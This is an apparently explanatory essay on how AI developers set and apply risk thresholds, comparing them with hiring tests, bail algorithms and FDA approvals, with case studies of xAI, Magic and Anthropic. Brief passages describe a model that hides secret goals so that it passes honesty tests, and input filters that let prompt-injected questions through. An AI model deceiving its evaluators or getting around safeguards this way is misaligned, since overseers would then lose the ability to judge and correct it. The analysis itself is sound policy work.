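The study uses a simple model to represent the good and bad reasons a manager might have for overruling the test. The manager's payoff from a hire is (1 − *k*)*a* + *kb*, where *a* is the worker's value to the firm, *b* is anything else that appeals to the manager (such as a shared hobby), and *k* is the weight on *b*. Managers with better private information about *a* will make more exceptions, but so will managers with a higher *k*. To tell these managers apart, we therefore have to look at how their hires turned out rather than how many exceptions they made.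 If managers mostly overruled the test because they had information it didn't capture, the ones who did so most often should have made the best hires.

Managers who made more exceptions made worse hires. Hoffman and colleagues found that, among managers at the same location, an exception rate one standard deviation higher was associated with 6 to 7 percent shorter employment. They also looked at applicants whom a manager had passed over and then hired in a later month. Greens passed over for a red applicant stayed about 14 percent longer than the red one, and yellows about 12 percent longer. Greens passed over for a yellow stayed 4 percent longer, but that estimate is noisy. Data on output per hour from six of the firms gave no sign that managers were giving up length of service for faster workers.

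The study had no data on job offers, so some apparent exceptions may be cases where every green applicant had turned the job down. The researchers controlled for local labor markets and the mix of applicants, which reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. They also warn that discretion may be more valuable in skilled work, and cite research finding that reviewers of scientific proposals pick up information about quality that résumés and other metrics don't capture. Judging whether a model could help a novice grow a pathogen seems closer to reviewing a proposal than to hiring call-center staff.

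### Judges who overrule a bail algorithm

Bail judges are a better test of skilled judgment. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) analyzed 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. The law required the judges to release most defendants while minimizing misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest before the case ended. An algorithm scored each defendant from facts such as age and previous convictions, and recommended release or detention. The judges overrode 12 percent of its recommendations to release and 54 percent of its recommendations to detain, or 18 percent overall.

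A judge who releases fewer people may see less misconduct just from being stricter. To separate skill from strictness, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80 percent of defendants, they estimated how much misconduct there would have been if the court had released the 80 percent with the lowest scores. Nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. But cases reached judges more or less by chance, and some judges released nearly everyone in a given range of scores, so the researchers could use those judges' results to estimate how defendants detained by stricter judges would have behaved.

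An estimated 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, while the other 10 percent beat it. An estimated 69 percent of all the judges would have done better by choosing at random. On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15 percent. Luck doesn't seem to explain the differences between judges, because those who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second (the correlation was 0.64 after adjusting for noise).

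The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the weaker ones, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. The two groups differed in how they used information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges put more weight on defendants' mental health, substance abuse and finances, while the weaker judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also overreacted after hearing the case of someone arrested for a serious violent offense while on release. They detained more unrelated, low-risk defendants, and misconduct did not detectably change.

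Angelova and colleagues also built an algorithm that imitated the judges' decisions using only the information available to the original algorithm. The better judges outperformed their imitations, so they were probably adding something useful. The weaker judges did worse than theirs, which means they could have improved by applying their usual policy more consistently.

The good judges would have been hard to identify in advance. Years of experience, a law degree and political affiliation did not predict skill. Only a background in law enforcement did, and former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be among the better judges. A developer that picks its panel by seniority may therefore miss the people whose overrides help.

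Rules affect people's decisions even when people may override them. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent in marginal cases, apparently because they changed the consequences a judge could face for a decision. An advisory cut-off probably affects a safety panel in the same way, since a release is harder to defend after the model has exceeded a published threshold.

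Public scrutiny can make people follow a recommendation without improving their judgment. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* that judges facing reelection became much more likely, just before the vote, to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. They soon returned to their earlier behavior, and misconduct rates barely changed.

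### Drugs that missed their endpoint

Drug approval looks more like an AI release because each product is new, a company wants to sell it, and a wrong decision could hurt people. Before a trial starts, the company names a primary endpoint, the outcome that will determine whether the trial succeeded. This keeps the company from measuring many outcomes and then choosing whichever came out well.

Johnston, Ross and Ramachandran found that 21 of the 210 drugs the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved between 2018 and 2021 had missed a primary endpoint, according to the medical news site HCPLive. The 21 drugs had 74 primary endpoints in total and missed 27. The FDA cited success in another pivotal trial (one of the main trials supporting an application) for 13 of the drugs, secondary or exploratory results for 10, and analyses done after the fact for 7, sometimes giving more than one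 reason for the same drug. Four drugs had only one pivotal trial each and missed every primary endpoint in it.

Of these reasons, a second trial with its own endpoint is much stronger than an analysis chosen after the data are in. The trial is an independent test that the drug could have failed, while an analyst can keep looking until they find something. In AI, the second trial is like an uplift trial, planned beforehand, in which a model that scored above the cut-off gives novices no help. The later analysis is like finding a reason to exclude the questions the model did well on.

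The FDA can legally approve a drug whose trial missed its endpoint. The law requires "substantial evidence" from adequate and well-controlled trials, which is a standard rather than a fixed rule, and *Regulators, Pivotal Clinical Trials, and Drug Regulation in the Age of COVID-19* notes that no US statute specifies what share of trials must succeed. The FDA was therefore using discretion it openly has, much as OpenAI openly keeps discretion by calling its test thresholds indicative.

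It's harder to say whether the FDA used this discretion well. Johnston and colleagues concluded that some of the 21 drugs had good evidence despite missing an endpoint, but that for others the evidence "was less clear". They didn't check whether these drugs turned out better or worse than others. They also had no access to rejected applications, so they couldn't tell how often a missed endpoint led to a refusal.

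The Alzheimer's drug aducanumab is the best-known dispute of this kind. According to *Monoclonal antibodies and small molecules*, a 2026 review, two large trials ended early in 2019 because they seemed unlikely to succeed, but a later analysis suggested that high doses had helped patients in one of them. None of the FDA's outside advisers voted for approval; ten voted against and one took neither side. The agency still approved the drug in 2021 because it reduced amyloid plaques, protein deposits in the brain that are a feature of the disease. Plaque reduction was a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that stands in for the benefit patients care about. The FDA's guidance, as *Public Policy Should Foster Alzheimer's Treatment Availability* describes it, leaves it to judgment whether a surrogate is reasonably likely to predict that benefit.

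Heidebrink and Paulson (2024), in *Lessons Learned from Approval of Aducanumab for Alzheimer's Disease*, call what followed a "failure to launch" and write that the drug did not deliver the hoped-for benefits. Few patients took it. Its maker, Biogen, dropped it in January 2024, although *Disease Modifying Monoclonal Antibodies and Symptomatic Pharmacological Treatment for Alzheimer's Disease* notes that the company cited other priorities and denied any concern about safety or efficacy. Two later antibodies that also target amyloid did slow patients' decline in their main trials, so the FDA had some basis for relying on plaques. Even with thousands of patients and years of follow-up, people can still argue about whether this override was a mistake.

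The FDA's record also suggests that exceptions can accumulate. The agency once normally required two pivotal trials, but the share of new drug approvals based on two fell from 81 percent in 1995 to 53 percent in 2017. Part of the change may reflect more drugs for rare diseases, where large trials are difficult. But *Analysis of Supportive Evidence for US Food and Drug Administration Approvals* describes standards as "loosening over time". An AI developer's standards could loosen in the same way, through a series of decisions that each seemed reasonable.

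### Few cases and almost no feedback

In the bail study, judges had about 600 cases each on average, and the estimates for individual judges were still generally too imprecise to identify reliably which ones were good. The developer in the earlier example makes 20 threshold determinations a year, so its panel would need 30 years to reach 600, and its tests and threat models would change many times in that period.

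The developer also wouldn't know whether its decisions were right. If it holds a model back or adds strong safeguards, nobody learns what would have happened otherwise. The same problem arises with detained defendants, but there researchers can look at similar people whom dozens of other judges released. If the developer releases the model and no catastrophe follows, it learns very little, because catastrophes would probably be rare even if its decisions were poor. After 20 releases without a catastrophe, it could rule out only a risk above about 14 percent per release (with 95 percent confidence). A risk of 1 percent per release would be alarming, but 20 releases at that risk would still pass without a catastrophe about 82 percent of the time.

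One can read this as an argument for binding the experts to the rule. People learn to predict by finding out when they were wrong, and a panel that never finds out can't become skilled or discover that it isn't. Even if its members know a lot of biology, they may not be able to tell which models would enable an attack. If most bail judges couldn't improve on a simple score in a job they did every week, it seems optimistic to assume that a safety panel can.

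But the lack of feedback weakens the case for the rule just as much. The formulas in these studies worked because someone had fitted them to outcomes. The hiring test drew on the performance of earlier workers, and the bail algorithm on the behavior of earlier defendants in the same city. The cut-off of 160 correct answers was set without any record of outcomes, so it is an expert guess. A developer that follows it lets the judgment of the people who set it override that of the people who have since examined the model, which is quite different from choosing a validated formula over a hunch.

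The 136 studies therefore don't establish that a cut-off would beat a panel at judging AI models, so the case for a cut-off has to rest on other grounds. Two of the findings above provide some support. First, the weaker bail judges would have gained from consistency alone. A developer can get consistency without outcome data by having its experts agree beforehand on how they will weigh each kind of evidence, though this removes only random variation in their judgments, not an error they all share. Second, in the terms of the hiring model, the people who set a cut-off before the results come in probably have a lower *k* than a panel that meets a week before the launch, because they have less reason to want a particular answer. But they also know less about the AI model, so whether the cut-off is the better choice depends on how much the panel has learned since it was set and how strong the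 pressure to release is. Both are hard to measure.

An override has to be right more than half the time only if the two possible mistakes are equally bad. Suppose that releasing a dangerous model is ten times as bad as delaying a harmless one. Then it is worth overriding a "release" verdict whenever the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds 1 in 11, and overriding a "delay" verdict only when the chance is below that. A vague worry from a good biologist might therefore justify overriding "release", but overriding "delay" requires something much closer to a decisive fact that the rule doesn't take into account.

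Developers could also create some of the missing feedback. Before an uplift trial, a developer could ask each panel member to predict how much the model will help the novices, then compare the predictions with the result. It could do the same for outside red teaming or a new benchmark, and record every override and the reasons for it. With a few dozen predictions a year, the developer might be able to identify members who consistently predict worse than a simple extrapolation from the previous model, but it would not learn whether the trials themselves are a good guide to what an attacker could do.

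## Writing a threshold that a test result can trigger

The imaginary developer's experts guessed that 160 correct answers out of 200 would be a worrying score. To make that guess, they had to translate a fear of mass death into a number on a biology test, and they lost information at every step.

### From a feared harm to a score

Ideally, a developer would begin by stating how much risk it accepts, as a combination of probability and severity. Aviation regulators do this when they set an acceptable chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. An AI developer might accept one chance in 100,000 per year that its model contributes to an attack that kills a thousand people, and then work out what the model must not be able to do. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, explains in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) that developers don't work this way yet because AI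 lacks aviation's long record of failures with well-understood causes.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. None of the frameworks stated its risk tolerance as a product of probability and severity. OpenAI, for instance, specifies how many casualties or how much damage would count as severe harm, but not what probability of that harm it would accept.

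Most developers therefore start from an ability, such as helping a novice grow a pathogen. That starting point leaves out the parts of an attack that don't depend on the model, including how many people would attempt one and whether they could get the materials. These factors change over time. Attackers may become more skilled or find cheaper ways to draw out a model's abilities, which makes the model more dangerous without changing its score. Ten of the twelve developers did little or nothing to track such changes, according to Stelling and colleagues.

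Next, the developer chooses a test and a cut-off. The choice of test can determine whether a model reaches the cut-off. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reports several biology results for the same model. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical laboratory work with viruses, Grok 4.1 scored 61 percent and human experts scored 22 percent. On a test of finding the mistake in a laboratory protocol, the model scored 37 percent and the experts 38 percent. On a test of interpreting figures from biology papers, it scored 34 percent and they scored 77 percent. If the cut-off had been set at the level of human experts, the model would have exceeded it on the virology test, missed it by one point on the protocol test, and missed it by 43 points on the figures test.

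### Thresholds in words and thresholds in scores

Most developers describe the threshold in words and use scores only as evidence. Microsoft, whose policy METR quotes, has four levels for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model is at the medium level if it gives some help to an expert with a PhD who wants to develop a known weapon. It reaches the high level if it gives "meaningful uplift" to someone with an ordinary science education who wants to do the same.

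A description like this is closely tied to the harm, and the developer can keep it when a test goes out of date. But people can reasonably disagree about what "meaningful" means. Eight of the twelve developers scored 10 percent or less for quantitative thresholds in the assessment by Stelling and colleagues. Anthropic has been open about this difficulty. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) records that the company was "uncertain how to choose a specific threshold", although it kept a list of particular weapons-related capabilities that would lead it to strengthen its safeguards.

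A score avoids such disputes, but it is only as good as the test.

Some thresholds contain a number that no test produces directly. One of OpenAI's thresholds for AI self-improvement is met if a generation of progress, such as the step from its o1 model to o3, takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and that pace lasts for several months. This is much more precise than "meaningful uplift", but somebody still has to judge what counts as a generation. Anthropic's threshold about doubling the pace of AI progress has the same problem. G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, uses a comparison instead. It presumes that its model is below a threshold if the model scores lower on public benchmarks than another company's model that evaluators have found to be definitively below that threshold. The check is mechanical, but it relies on someone else's judgment of the other model.

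### xAI's limits on lying and dangerous answers

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has come closest to letting scores decide. In February 2025, xAI (2025) published a draft framework with example figures, including 15 percent on the virology test, where the average expert virologist scored 22.1 percent. The company said it would choose the actual benchmarks and thresholds in a later version. That July it released Grok 4 without the safety report that is customary in the industry, as Nolan (2025) reported in Fortune.

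The finished framework came in August. xAI (2025) dropped the example figures and set two conditions for deploying a model:

- It must give dishonest answers less than 1 time in 2 on a benchmark called MASK.
- It must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, from a set that xAI developed with the biosecurity group SecureBio.

xAI used the limit on restricted questions as a proxy for the risk that someone would use the model in an attack causing more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage. It used the limit on dishonesty as a proxy for loss of control, because it thought that a tendency to deceive could make a model harder to control.

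MASK asks a model the same question in two settings. In one example, the model plays a marketing assistant at the San Diego Zoo in 2022, and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. The testers also ask the model about the mammoths without that role. If the model has a consistent belief and contradicts it under pressure, they count the answer as a lie.

*xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the blog AI Lab Watch, argues that xAI's 50 percent limit on lying in the MASK test has almost nothing to do with catastrophic loss of control. MASK mostly measures whether a model will lie because its instructions push it toward a conclusion. A model with secret goals could behave honestly during testing so that the company would deploy it. The post also calls the limit far too lenient, especially since evasions and refusals don't count as lies. Grok 2 lied on 63 percent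 of the questions and was honest on only 14 percent, so a model could meet xAI's limit and still rarely tell the truth.

xAI could have met the last objection by choosing a lower figure. It couldn't have met the others that way, because a model that hides its goals would pass at any cut-off. A low score on MASK might still be good news about a model's honesty with its users, but that isn't the danger for which xAI set the limit.

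The limit on restricted questions is a better proxy because it measures something an attacker would receive, but xAI didn't specify whether the limit applies when users try to get around the safeguards. For Grok 4.1, xAI reported that its input filter missed 3 percent of restricted biology questions, but 20 percent when testers added a prompt injection (text designed to hijack the system). For chemistry, the figures were 0 and 12 percent. The filter alone would therefore meet a 5 percent limit only without these attacks. The model may refuse some of the questions that get through, so the share it answers could be lower. The AI Lab Watch post adds that an average over a fixed set of questions can mislead, because an attacker who finds one method that works can use it every time.

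xAI departed from its limit on dishonesty after about a week. The *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) reports a dishonesty rate of 71.9 percent for a new coding model, which the company released anyway. xAI argued that few people would use the model as a general assistant and that its dangerous capabilities were weaker than Grok 4's. These are sensible considerations, and the release may have been harmless. But the framework made no exception for coding models or weak ones. xAI didn't acknowledge that it was departing from its own rule, though readers could tell because the rule set a numerical limit.

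Later models stayed close to the threshold. Microsoft's catalog page *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning* gives that model a dishonesty rate of 47 percent with reasoning and 63 percent without. Grok 4.1 scored 49 percent with reasoning and 46 percent without, up from 43 percent for Grok 4. MASK has 1,000 questions, so a result of 49 percent has a margin of error of about three points either way, and xAI couldn't be confident which side of the threshold the reasoning version was on.

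xAI (2025) repeated both limits in December, in a version written to comply with California's new law. By June 2026 they were gone. xAI (2026) now refers to risk tiers and safety margins without giving figures, and bases its final decision on "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence". The company still runs the honesty test. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* lists a version called MASK-Rectified, and a revision of xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) corrected the MASK result five days after the card's date. Since the framework no longer contains a limit, a correction like that can't turn a pass into a failure.

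### Magic's coding trigger

Magic, a small company that builds AI for programming, used a benchmark score to decide when to start testing for dangerous capabilities. The policy, as METR quotes it, applies when a model scores above 50 percent on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, at the end of a training run. Magic must then add a full system of dangerous-capability evaluations and planned safeguards to its policy before it does much further development or releases the model. If the evaluations aren't ready, it must halt development until they are.

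The 50 percent threshold marks the point at which a model is close enough to the frontier that Magic can no longer assume it is harmless, which doesn't mean the model is dangerous. METR has published a template for companies that, like Magic, run only cheap tests while their models are well behind the best ones and switch to thorough testing when a measure of general capability passes a threshold.

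Programming skill is an indirect measure of most of the dangers Magic lists, which include help with biological weapons. A model could know a lot of virology and still be poor at programming. Stelling and colleagues credited Magic for using numbers and for requiring its board, with advice from outside experts, to approve any change of benchmark. But they noted that Magic described no method for modeling risks. Its policy therefore gives no reason for setting the line at 50 percent rather than 40 or 60.

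This matters less for Magic than it would for xAI, because a cut-off that is too low leads Magic to spend some time and money testing a harmless model, while a misplaced cut-off may lead xAI to release a dangerous one. A trigger for further testing can be fairly crude as long as any error makes the testing happen too early rather than too late. Other companies have used mechanical triggers in the same way. Anthropic's 2025 policy called for a comprehensive assessment when a model had at least four times the effective compute (training computation adjusted for better methods) of the last one assessed, or when six months of other improvements had accumulated. Naver, a South Korean internet company, aims to evaluate its systems every three months, or sooner if their performance has increased sixfold.

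Magic's policy still included the trigger when METR compared the frameworks in December 2025. There seems to be no public record of whether any of Magic's models has reached 50 percent.

### Safety margins and early warnings

If a developer sets its cut-off at the score it expects from a model it fears, it will miss many such models. Suppose the imaginary developer's experts fear a model that can answer 80 percent of all questions of this type. On a set of 200 questions, such a model would score 160 on average, but by chance it would score below 160 nearly half the time. To catch it about 98 times in 100, the developer has to lower the cut-off to 149. The model that scored 156 would then need safeguards.

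The difference between 149 and 160 is a safety margin that covers only chance variation in the test result. A margin may also have to allow for testers who failed to bring out the model's full ability, for progress before the next test, and for safeguards that work less well than the developer hopes. The developer can calculate the margin for chance but can only estimate the rest, which is partly why Anthropic dropped its sixfold buffer.

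An early-warning threshold gives the developer time to prepare. Suppose scores on this test have been rising by 5 questions a month, and the developer needs six months to protect its model weights against theft. It should start that work when a model scores 119, which is 30 below the cut-off. The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) uses a similar scheme for seven areas of risk, from cyberattacks to collusion between AI systems. Its "yellow lines" are early warnings, and its "red lines" mark risk levels the laboratory considers intolerable.

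Early warnings work best when progress is steady. If a new training method raises the score from 110 to 165 between consecutive tests, the developer gets no warning. The developer could set the yellow line even lower, but then nearly every model would cross it and staff would learn to ignore it.

### What the European code requires

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives companies a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under the requirements METR quotes, a company that signs the code must define tiers for each risk by what a model can do, although it may add other measures, such as the model's tendencies or an estimate of the risk. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. The company may proceed only if it determines that the risks are acceptable. It must also run lighter tests at trigger points, which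 it can define by time, training computation or stage of development, among other things.

A threshold can be "measurable" without being a benchmark score. A description such as Microsoft's could arguably qualify if a company also specified an uplift trial to show whether a model fits it. The requirement for an unreached tier is useful because models keep passing old thresholds. A company whose model has reached every tier has to add a higher one, so it always has a threshold to test for.

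But each company decides how high to set its tiers. It could satisfy the code's wording with a top tier so extreme that no model would reach it for years. The EU's AI Office receives the frameworks and could object, but the public may learn little. For example, xAI's current framework uses the code's terms for tiers and margins but gives no figures.

### What a passed test means

Even a well-placed cut-off tells a developer only part of what it needs to know. Suppose that safeguards on a harmless model cost 1 unit, in delays and in annoyance to legitimate users, while releasing a dangerous model without safeguards costs 49. Let *p* be the probability that the model is dangerous. The expected cost of leaving the safeguards off is 49*p*. The expected cost of applying them is 1 − *p*, because they are wasted only if the model is harmless. The two are equal when *p* = 1/(1 + 49), or 2 percent.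 Above that, the developer should apply the safeguards. (This assumes that they work. If they prevented only half of the harm, the figure would be nearly 4 percent.)

Suppose the developer has a test that flags 80 percent of dangerous models and 10 percent of safe ones. To interpret a pass, it also needs the prior, which is the probability, before seeing the result, that the model is dangerous. The prior might be 20 percent for a model much larger than any before it, and 5 percent for a modest update of a well-studied one. The table shows the expected results for 1,000 models of each type.

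| | Prior of 20% | Prior of 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models | 200 | 50 |
| Dangerous models that pass | 40 | 10 |
| Safe models that pass | 720 | 855 |
| Chance of danger after a pass | 40/760 = 5.3% | 10/865 = 1.2% |
| Chance of danger after a flag | 160/240 = 66.7% | 40/135 = 29.6% |

The modest update can go out with ordinary protections if it passes, because 1.2 percent is below the 2 percent line. The much larger model needs safeguards even if it passes the same test with the same score. The developer didn't need to run this test on the larger model for this decision, because neither result could have changed it. With these costs, the test can affect the decision only if the prior is between about 0.25 percent and 8.4 percent.

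The developer could clear the larger model with a better test or a second test. If the better test still flagged 10 percent of safe models, it would have to catch about 93 percent of dangerous ones instead of 80. If the second test were as good as the first, passing both would reduce the chance of danger to 1.2 percent, but only if the tests' errors were independent. Two tests by the same team would probably miss some of the same dangerous models.

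The developer could also lower the cut-off. Suppose a lower cut-off flags 90 percent of dangerous models but also 25 percent of safe ones. The next table gives the expected loss for 1,000 models, counting 49 for each dangerous model missed and 1 for each safe model given needless safeguards.

| Prior | Original cut-off | Lower cut-off | Safeguards on every model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 197 | 297 | 990 |
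| 5% | 585 | 483 | 950 |
| 20% | 2,040 | 1,180 | 800 |

The original cut-off is best when the prior is 1 percent, and the lower one is best when it is 5 percent. At 20 percent, the best choice is to skip the test and protect every model. The right cut-off therefore depends on how likely the developer thought the model was to be dangerous before testing it. A developer that uses the same cut-off for every model is in effect treating them all as equally likely to be dangerous.

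Real developers don't know any of these numbers well. To learn that a test catches 80 percent of dangerous models, they would need a collection of models already known to be dangerous. They could instead check how often the cheap test agrees with uplift trials, although the trials are imperfect too. The calculation is still useful with rough numbers, because it shows which disagreements about them would change the decision.

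### Who should choose the costs and the prior

A developer that never writes down a prior, or how bad each kind of error would be, still acts as if it had assumed both. Suppose it believes that a model has a 20 percent chance of being dangerous, and releases it without safeguards after it passes the test above. At that prior, 18 safe models would pass for every dangerous one, so the release makes sense only if a missed danger is less than 18 times as bad as needless safeguards. If the developer thinks a missed danger is 49 times as bad, its prior must have been below 8.4 percent. An outsider who knows only that the score was below 160 can't tell whether the developer thought a missed danger was less serious or a dangerous model less likely.

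How much worse an epidemic would be than a delay is mainly a question of values, and the company is in a poor position to answer it alone. It bears most of the cost of a delay, while strangers would bear most of the harm from an epidemic. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members are AI developers, accepts that setting limits on risk involves "difficult discussions around normative tradeoffs" and should include people from across the AI life cycle. But Stelling and colleagues found that no company documented a process for deciding how much risk to tolerate. Google DeepMind scored 10 percent for seeking guidance from regulators or the public, and every other company scored zero.

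They also found clauses in OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks that let a company take its competitors' practices into account. Anthropic, for instance, might lower its required safeguards if another developer had released a similarly dangerous model without equivalent ones, because its own model would then add little to the risk. In the example, this reduces the 49. The reasoning can be sound for a single company, but if every company follows it, the least careful one sets the standard for all of them. A government could avoid this by setting one ratio for the whole industry. It would have to defend an uncomfortable number in public, as governments already do for aircraft.

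The prior is a factual question, and the developer's own staff probably know the most about it. They know how much computation went into the model, how the previous one scored and what has changed in training. They also know when the launch is planned, which could bias their estimates. As a reasonable compromise, the staff and a few outside experts could write down their estimates before the test and publish them with the result. If the estimates range from 1 to 6 percent, a pass is enough to justify release for everyone who accepts the assumptions about how much harm a wrong decision would do. If one expert says 5 percent and another says 20, they can agree about every score and still disagree about the release. A fixed cut-off would then decide between them without anyone having to explain why.

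## Acting when a dangerous capability cannot be ruled out

When people can't agree from the same test results whether a model is dangerous, the outcome depends on who has to prove what. The imaginary model, for example, scored 156 against a cut-off of 160. If stronger safeguards are required only once someone has shown that the model can help a novice make a weapon, the developer doesn't have to add them. If they are required until the developer has shown that the model can't, the developer does have to add them, because a score this close to the cut-off isn't strong enough evidence.

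Anthropic had committed to the second arrangement by the time it tested Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It could not show that the model was safely below its threshold for weapons, so it released the model with the stronger safeguards, even though it had not shown that the model was above the threshold. OpenAI made a similar decision about ChatGPT agent two months later.

### The burden of proof

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) allowed the company to keep a model on its baseline safeguards, ASL-2, only if thorough testing showed that the model was "sufficiently below" every capability threshold. Anthropic had to make a convincing case that it had identified the most likely and most harmful ways to misuse the model, and its tests had to give strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills. Anthropic also had to show that researchers with a realistic attacker's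 resources couldn't draw those skills out, even from a version without safety training, and to estimate how much the results might improve before the next round of testing. If it couldn't show that the model was sufficiently below the thresholds, it had to "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold".

A model could therefore be below the threshold on the day of the test and still need the stronger safeguards. People keep finding better ways to use a model after its release, and a thief could train a stolen copy further, so the company had to allow for some increase in capability after the test.

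The policy did not define "sufficiently" with a number. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer still had to decide which cases were doubtful before the burden of proof could determine what to do.

### The decision on Claude 3.7 Sonnet

Anthropic had faced a fairly close case three months earlier. The *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* describes two uplift trials, one with Anthropic employees and one with outsiders hired through a contractor, Sepal. Participants had 12 hours over two days to write a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, and others also had a version of the model without safeguards. Deloitte, a consulting firm, graded the plans.

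The outsiders averaged 24 percent without the model and 50 percent with it, and the employees averaged 27 and 57 percent. The uplift, which is the second figure divided by the first, was about 2.1 in both trials. Anthropic's threat analysis suggested that an uplift of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable, and that 5 or more would add significant risk. The company had also registered in advance that an average of 80 percent in the assisted group would indicate ASL-3 capabilities. The results of both trials were below all three thresholds. One employee scored 91 percent with the model's help, but even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail.

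The model scored 69.7 percent on a long virology task, a less reassuring result. A score below 50 percent would have ruled out ASL-3 capabilities, and a score above 80 percent would have ruled them in. Scores in between required more evaluation.

The team that ran the tests and a second internal team that criticized its work exchanged several rounds of feedback before Anthropic settled on ASL-2. The company evidently didn't think each test had to rule out the danger on its own, as long as the evidence as a whole did. It also warned of a "substantial probability" that its next model would need ASL-3.

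### What the tests of Claude Opus 4 found

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for its next models, Claude Opus 4 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, distinguishes tests designed to rule a capability out from tests designed to rule it in. A model that does badly at a set of necessary subtasks probably can't do the whole job, so poor results can rule a capability out with fairly little effort. Success at the subtasks doesn't establish that a novice could do the whole job with the model's help, so ruling a capability in usually takes a trial with human participants, which is much harder to run. Most of Anthropic's tests were designed to rule capabilities out.

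Anthropic repeated the weapons-acquisition trial with groups of 8 to 10 outside participants, who had up to two days. The group with only the internet averaged 25 percent, the group with Sonnet 4 averaged 42 percent (an uplift of 1.70), and the group with Opus 4 averaged 63 percent (an uplift of 2.53). Again, every participant made at least one critical mistake.

The uplift of 2.53 was below 2.8, the level Anthropic had called acceptable before the trial. A fixed rule based on this result alone would have cleared Opus 4. Anthropic instead concluded that the result was "sufficiently close that we are unable to rule out ASL-3".

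The size of the groups supports this. Anthropic gives a range of plus or minus 13 points for each of the first two averages. If that is the spread between individual participants, and each group had nine people, the true uplift could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.8 to 3.6 (at the 95 percent level). If it is a margin of error on the average, the range is wider. If the group without the model had averaged 22 percent instead of 25, the same model would have shown an uplift of 2.86, which is above the cut-off.

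Changes in grading can also shift the figure. Deloitte had updated its rubric since the earlier trials, and under the new one the uplift from Claude 3.7 Sonnet was 1.53 instead of about 2.1, while the cut-off stayed at 2.8.

Deloitte's biosecurity staff also spent three days questioning the models about weapons development. Anthropic asked for a report on whether releasing each model without ASL-3 safeguards would meaningfully increase the risk, rather than setting a cut-off for the exercise. The table lists the main biological tests for the ASL-3 threshold. The models had five attempts at each of the two virology tasks.

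| Test | Cut-off | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons-acquisition trial | Uplift of 2.8 or less is acceptable, 5 or more is significant added risk | 2.53 | 1.70 |
| Long virology task 1 | Below 50% rules out, above 80% rules in | 83% | 55% |
| Long virology task 2 | Same | 72% | 63.5% |
| Virology questions with images | Experts' average of 22.1% | Above | Above |
| Questions about biological weapons | As good as experts on 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 |
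| Four parts of LAB-Bench | Human level on all four | Three of four | Close to human level on three |
| Designing DNA that evades screening | A workable design that several screening methods miss | Not reached | Not reached |
| Expert red teaming | None | Substantially more risk at some steps | Some improvement, too little to increase harm |

The results of the acquisition trial, the weapons questions, LAB-Bench and the DNA test could support releasing Opus 4 with ordinary safeguards, but the first virology task, where the model passed the cut-off for ruling the capability in, could support stronger ones. People on either side could object to particular tests. Anthropic considered the weapons questions unreliable because people graded them by hand, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already beaten the experts' average on the questions with images.

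The red team's opinion seems to have mattered a good deal. Several outside testers told Anthropic that Opus 4 performed "qualitatively differently" from any model they had tested before. If the policy had required proof of danger, Anthropic could have dismissed this as easily as the impression of the biologist who liked the imaginary model's advice on cell cultures. But the policy required proof of safety, so Anthropic needed a good reason to dismiss it.

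### A decision made partly in advance

Anthropic had reasons beyond the test results for activating its ASL-3 protections. According to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company decided after launching Claude 3.7 Sonnet to apply them to its next frontier model, even if it had not yet determined that the model needed them. It wanted the safeguards working before a model certainly required them, and it expected to need practice to get them right.

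The tests of Opus 4 probably could not have led to a release under ASL-2, or at least the results would have had to be very reassuring. The tests still mattered because Anthropic had to determine whether Sonnet 4 needed the same treatment and confirm that Opus 4 didn't need the stronger safeguards of ASL-4.

Anthropic also noted that the closer a model is to a threshold, the longer it takes to determine whether the model has crossed it. A developer that insists on a firm answer must either delay the release while it runs more tests or release the model with weak safeguards in the meantime. With ASL-3 safeguards in place, Anthropic could release Opus 4 and continue to test it.

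### What ASL-3 added

ASL-2 already included training the model to refuse dangerous requests and protecting its weights against opportunistic thieves. ASL-3 added classifiers, separate AI models that monitored users' requests and Opus 4's answers in real time and blocked a narrow range of dangerous material. At first they covered only biological weapons. Slower, more thorough classifiers searched past conversations for attacks the first set had missed. Anthropic paid outsiders up to $26,000 for reporting a jailbreak (a way of prompting that gets around the safeguards) that worked across many questions. It could also exempt vetted organizations, such as laboratories with a legitimate need for the blocked information.

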